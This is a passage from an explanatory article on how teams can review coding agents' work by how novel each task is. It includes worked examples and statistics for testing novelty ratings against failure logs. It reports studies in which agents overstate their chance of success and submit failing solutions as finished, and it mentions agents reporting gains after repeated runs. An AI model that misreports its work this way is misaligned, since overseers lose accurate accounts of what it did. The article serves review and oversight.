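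Exposure to published questions doesn't seem to distort the test. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions. But the questions cover general facts, and the models answer without tools, so the rates don't measure how often a coding agent is wrong when it reports that a task is finished.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had agents estimate their chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. On the tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher. One Gemini model's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, so they barely distinguished easy tasks from hard ones. When agents reviewed finished work with an adversarial prompt instead of a standard one, the share of failed tasks given estimates of 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

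Submitting a solution is no better a sign of success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports that one model submitted a solution in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found agents overconfident under all three methods tested, but describes their confidence estimates as useful for ranking. Once a team has checked that the ranking holds for its own agent, it could read the work with the lowest estimates first. It still shouldn't treat an estimate of 90% as a 10% chance of failure.

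### Rating three tasks

Suppose that a team uses Claude Fable 5.1, which has a training cutoff of June 2026 and came out in September. In December the team gives it three tasks:

- fix a bug in Django's date fields that users first reported in October
- move the company's private scheduler to a database library that came out in November
- write a new algorithm for the scheduler, which must spread jobs over machines under a rule for which nobody has published a method

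| Task | Task exposure | Project | Component | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django fix | none | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| Library migration | none | new | new | familiar |
| New algorithm | none | new | familiar | new |

Adding up the entries would give the migration and the algorithm the same score, although they need quite different checks.

The Django bug is newer than the model, so the model can't have memorised the solution. However, a great deal of material about Django is public, and the project's history contains many similar fixes. The most likely problems are that the fix suits an older version of Django's code or covers only one of several affected places. The reviewer should compare the edited function with its current version, search for other fields that share the faulty code, and try a few similar inputs, such as an empty date.

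In the library migration, the release date alone shows that the task has a new component. The reviewer should first check in the log whether the agent opened the library's documentation, then compare every call in the change with it. Calls that resemble the old library's need the most care, because they may run without errors but behave slightly differently, typically in default settings or the handling of a lost connection. Running the old and new versions on the same stored jobs will show many differences without the reviewer having to read the code.

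Dates, footprints and closed-book questions don't reveal that an algorithm is new when the code is ordinary Python. The reviewer has to recognise this from the task's description and from a search that finds methods only for related problems. The agent may then have used a standard algorithm that solves one of those related problems instead. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the agent's answers with an exhaustive search on tiny cases. For example, there are only 729 ways to assign six jobs to three machines, so a short program can try them all. If the agent reports a speed or quality gain, the reviewer should repeat the measurement and find out how many runs the agent made before reporting the gain.

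### Checking the ratings against a team's record

A team can test whether such ratings predict errors in its own work. To do so, it rates each task before the agent starts, decides in advance what counts as a failure (for example, a bug confirmed within 30 days), and records the result with the model's name.

In an invented log, the team has rated 40 tasks as familiar and 20 as new in component. Four of the familiar tasks failed (10%) and six of the novel ones (30%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of

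$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{40}+\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{20}} = 0.20 \pm 0.22,$$

or about −2 to 42 points. The true difference could be zero or twice what the team observed. If the ratings had no connection with failure, chance would still put six or more of the ten failures among the novel tasks about 6% of the time.

A larger log would settle the matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 30%, each group needs about

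$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.1\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.7)}{(0.3-0.1)^2} \approx 60$$

tasks. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, each group would need almost 200. A small team may change models before it gets that far, and a new model with a later cutoff can turn a new library into a familiar one.

Novel tasks may also fail more often because they are larger or harder. The same 60 tasks could divide like this:

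| | Familiar tasks that failed | Novel tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 of 32 (3%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Large | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| All | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Among large tasks, the novel ones fail no more often than the familiar ones. The 20-point difference appears only because 80% of the novel tasks are large, compared with 20% of the familiar ones. To get one adjusted figure, the team takes the difference *d* within each size group and averages these with the weights

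$$w = \frac{n_{\text{familiar}}\times n_{\text{novel}}}{n_{\text{familiar}}+n_{\text{novel}}}.$$

The weights are 3.6 for small tasks and 5.3 for large ones, and the adjusted difference is about −1 point. For this log, the team would do better to review large tasks first and ignore novelty.

Task size should be the size the team expected, rather than the number of lines the agent wrote. An agent may write more code because it doesn't know a library, so adjusting for lines written would hide part of the effect of novelty. For difficulty, an engineer who knows the project can estimate how many hours each task would take a person, before the run and without seeing the novelty rating.

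With more data, a logistic regression can adjust for novelty, size and difficulty at once by modelling the log-odds of failure as the sum of their effects. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten failures per factor, so this log, with ten failures in all, could support only one factor.

If reviewers read novel work more closely than familiar work, they can record more failures in it even when both contain errors equally often. Suppose that 30% of the tasks in each group contain an error, and reviewers find 90% of the errors in novel work but 40% of those in familiar work. They would then record failure rates of 27% for novel work and 12% for familiar work. To prevent this, the team should pick some familiar tasks at random and have someone read them just as closely, preferably without knowing the novelty rating.
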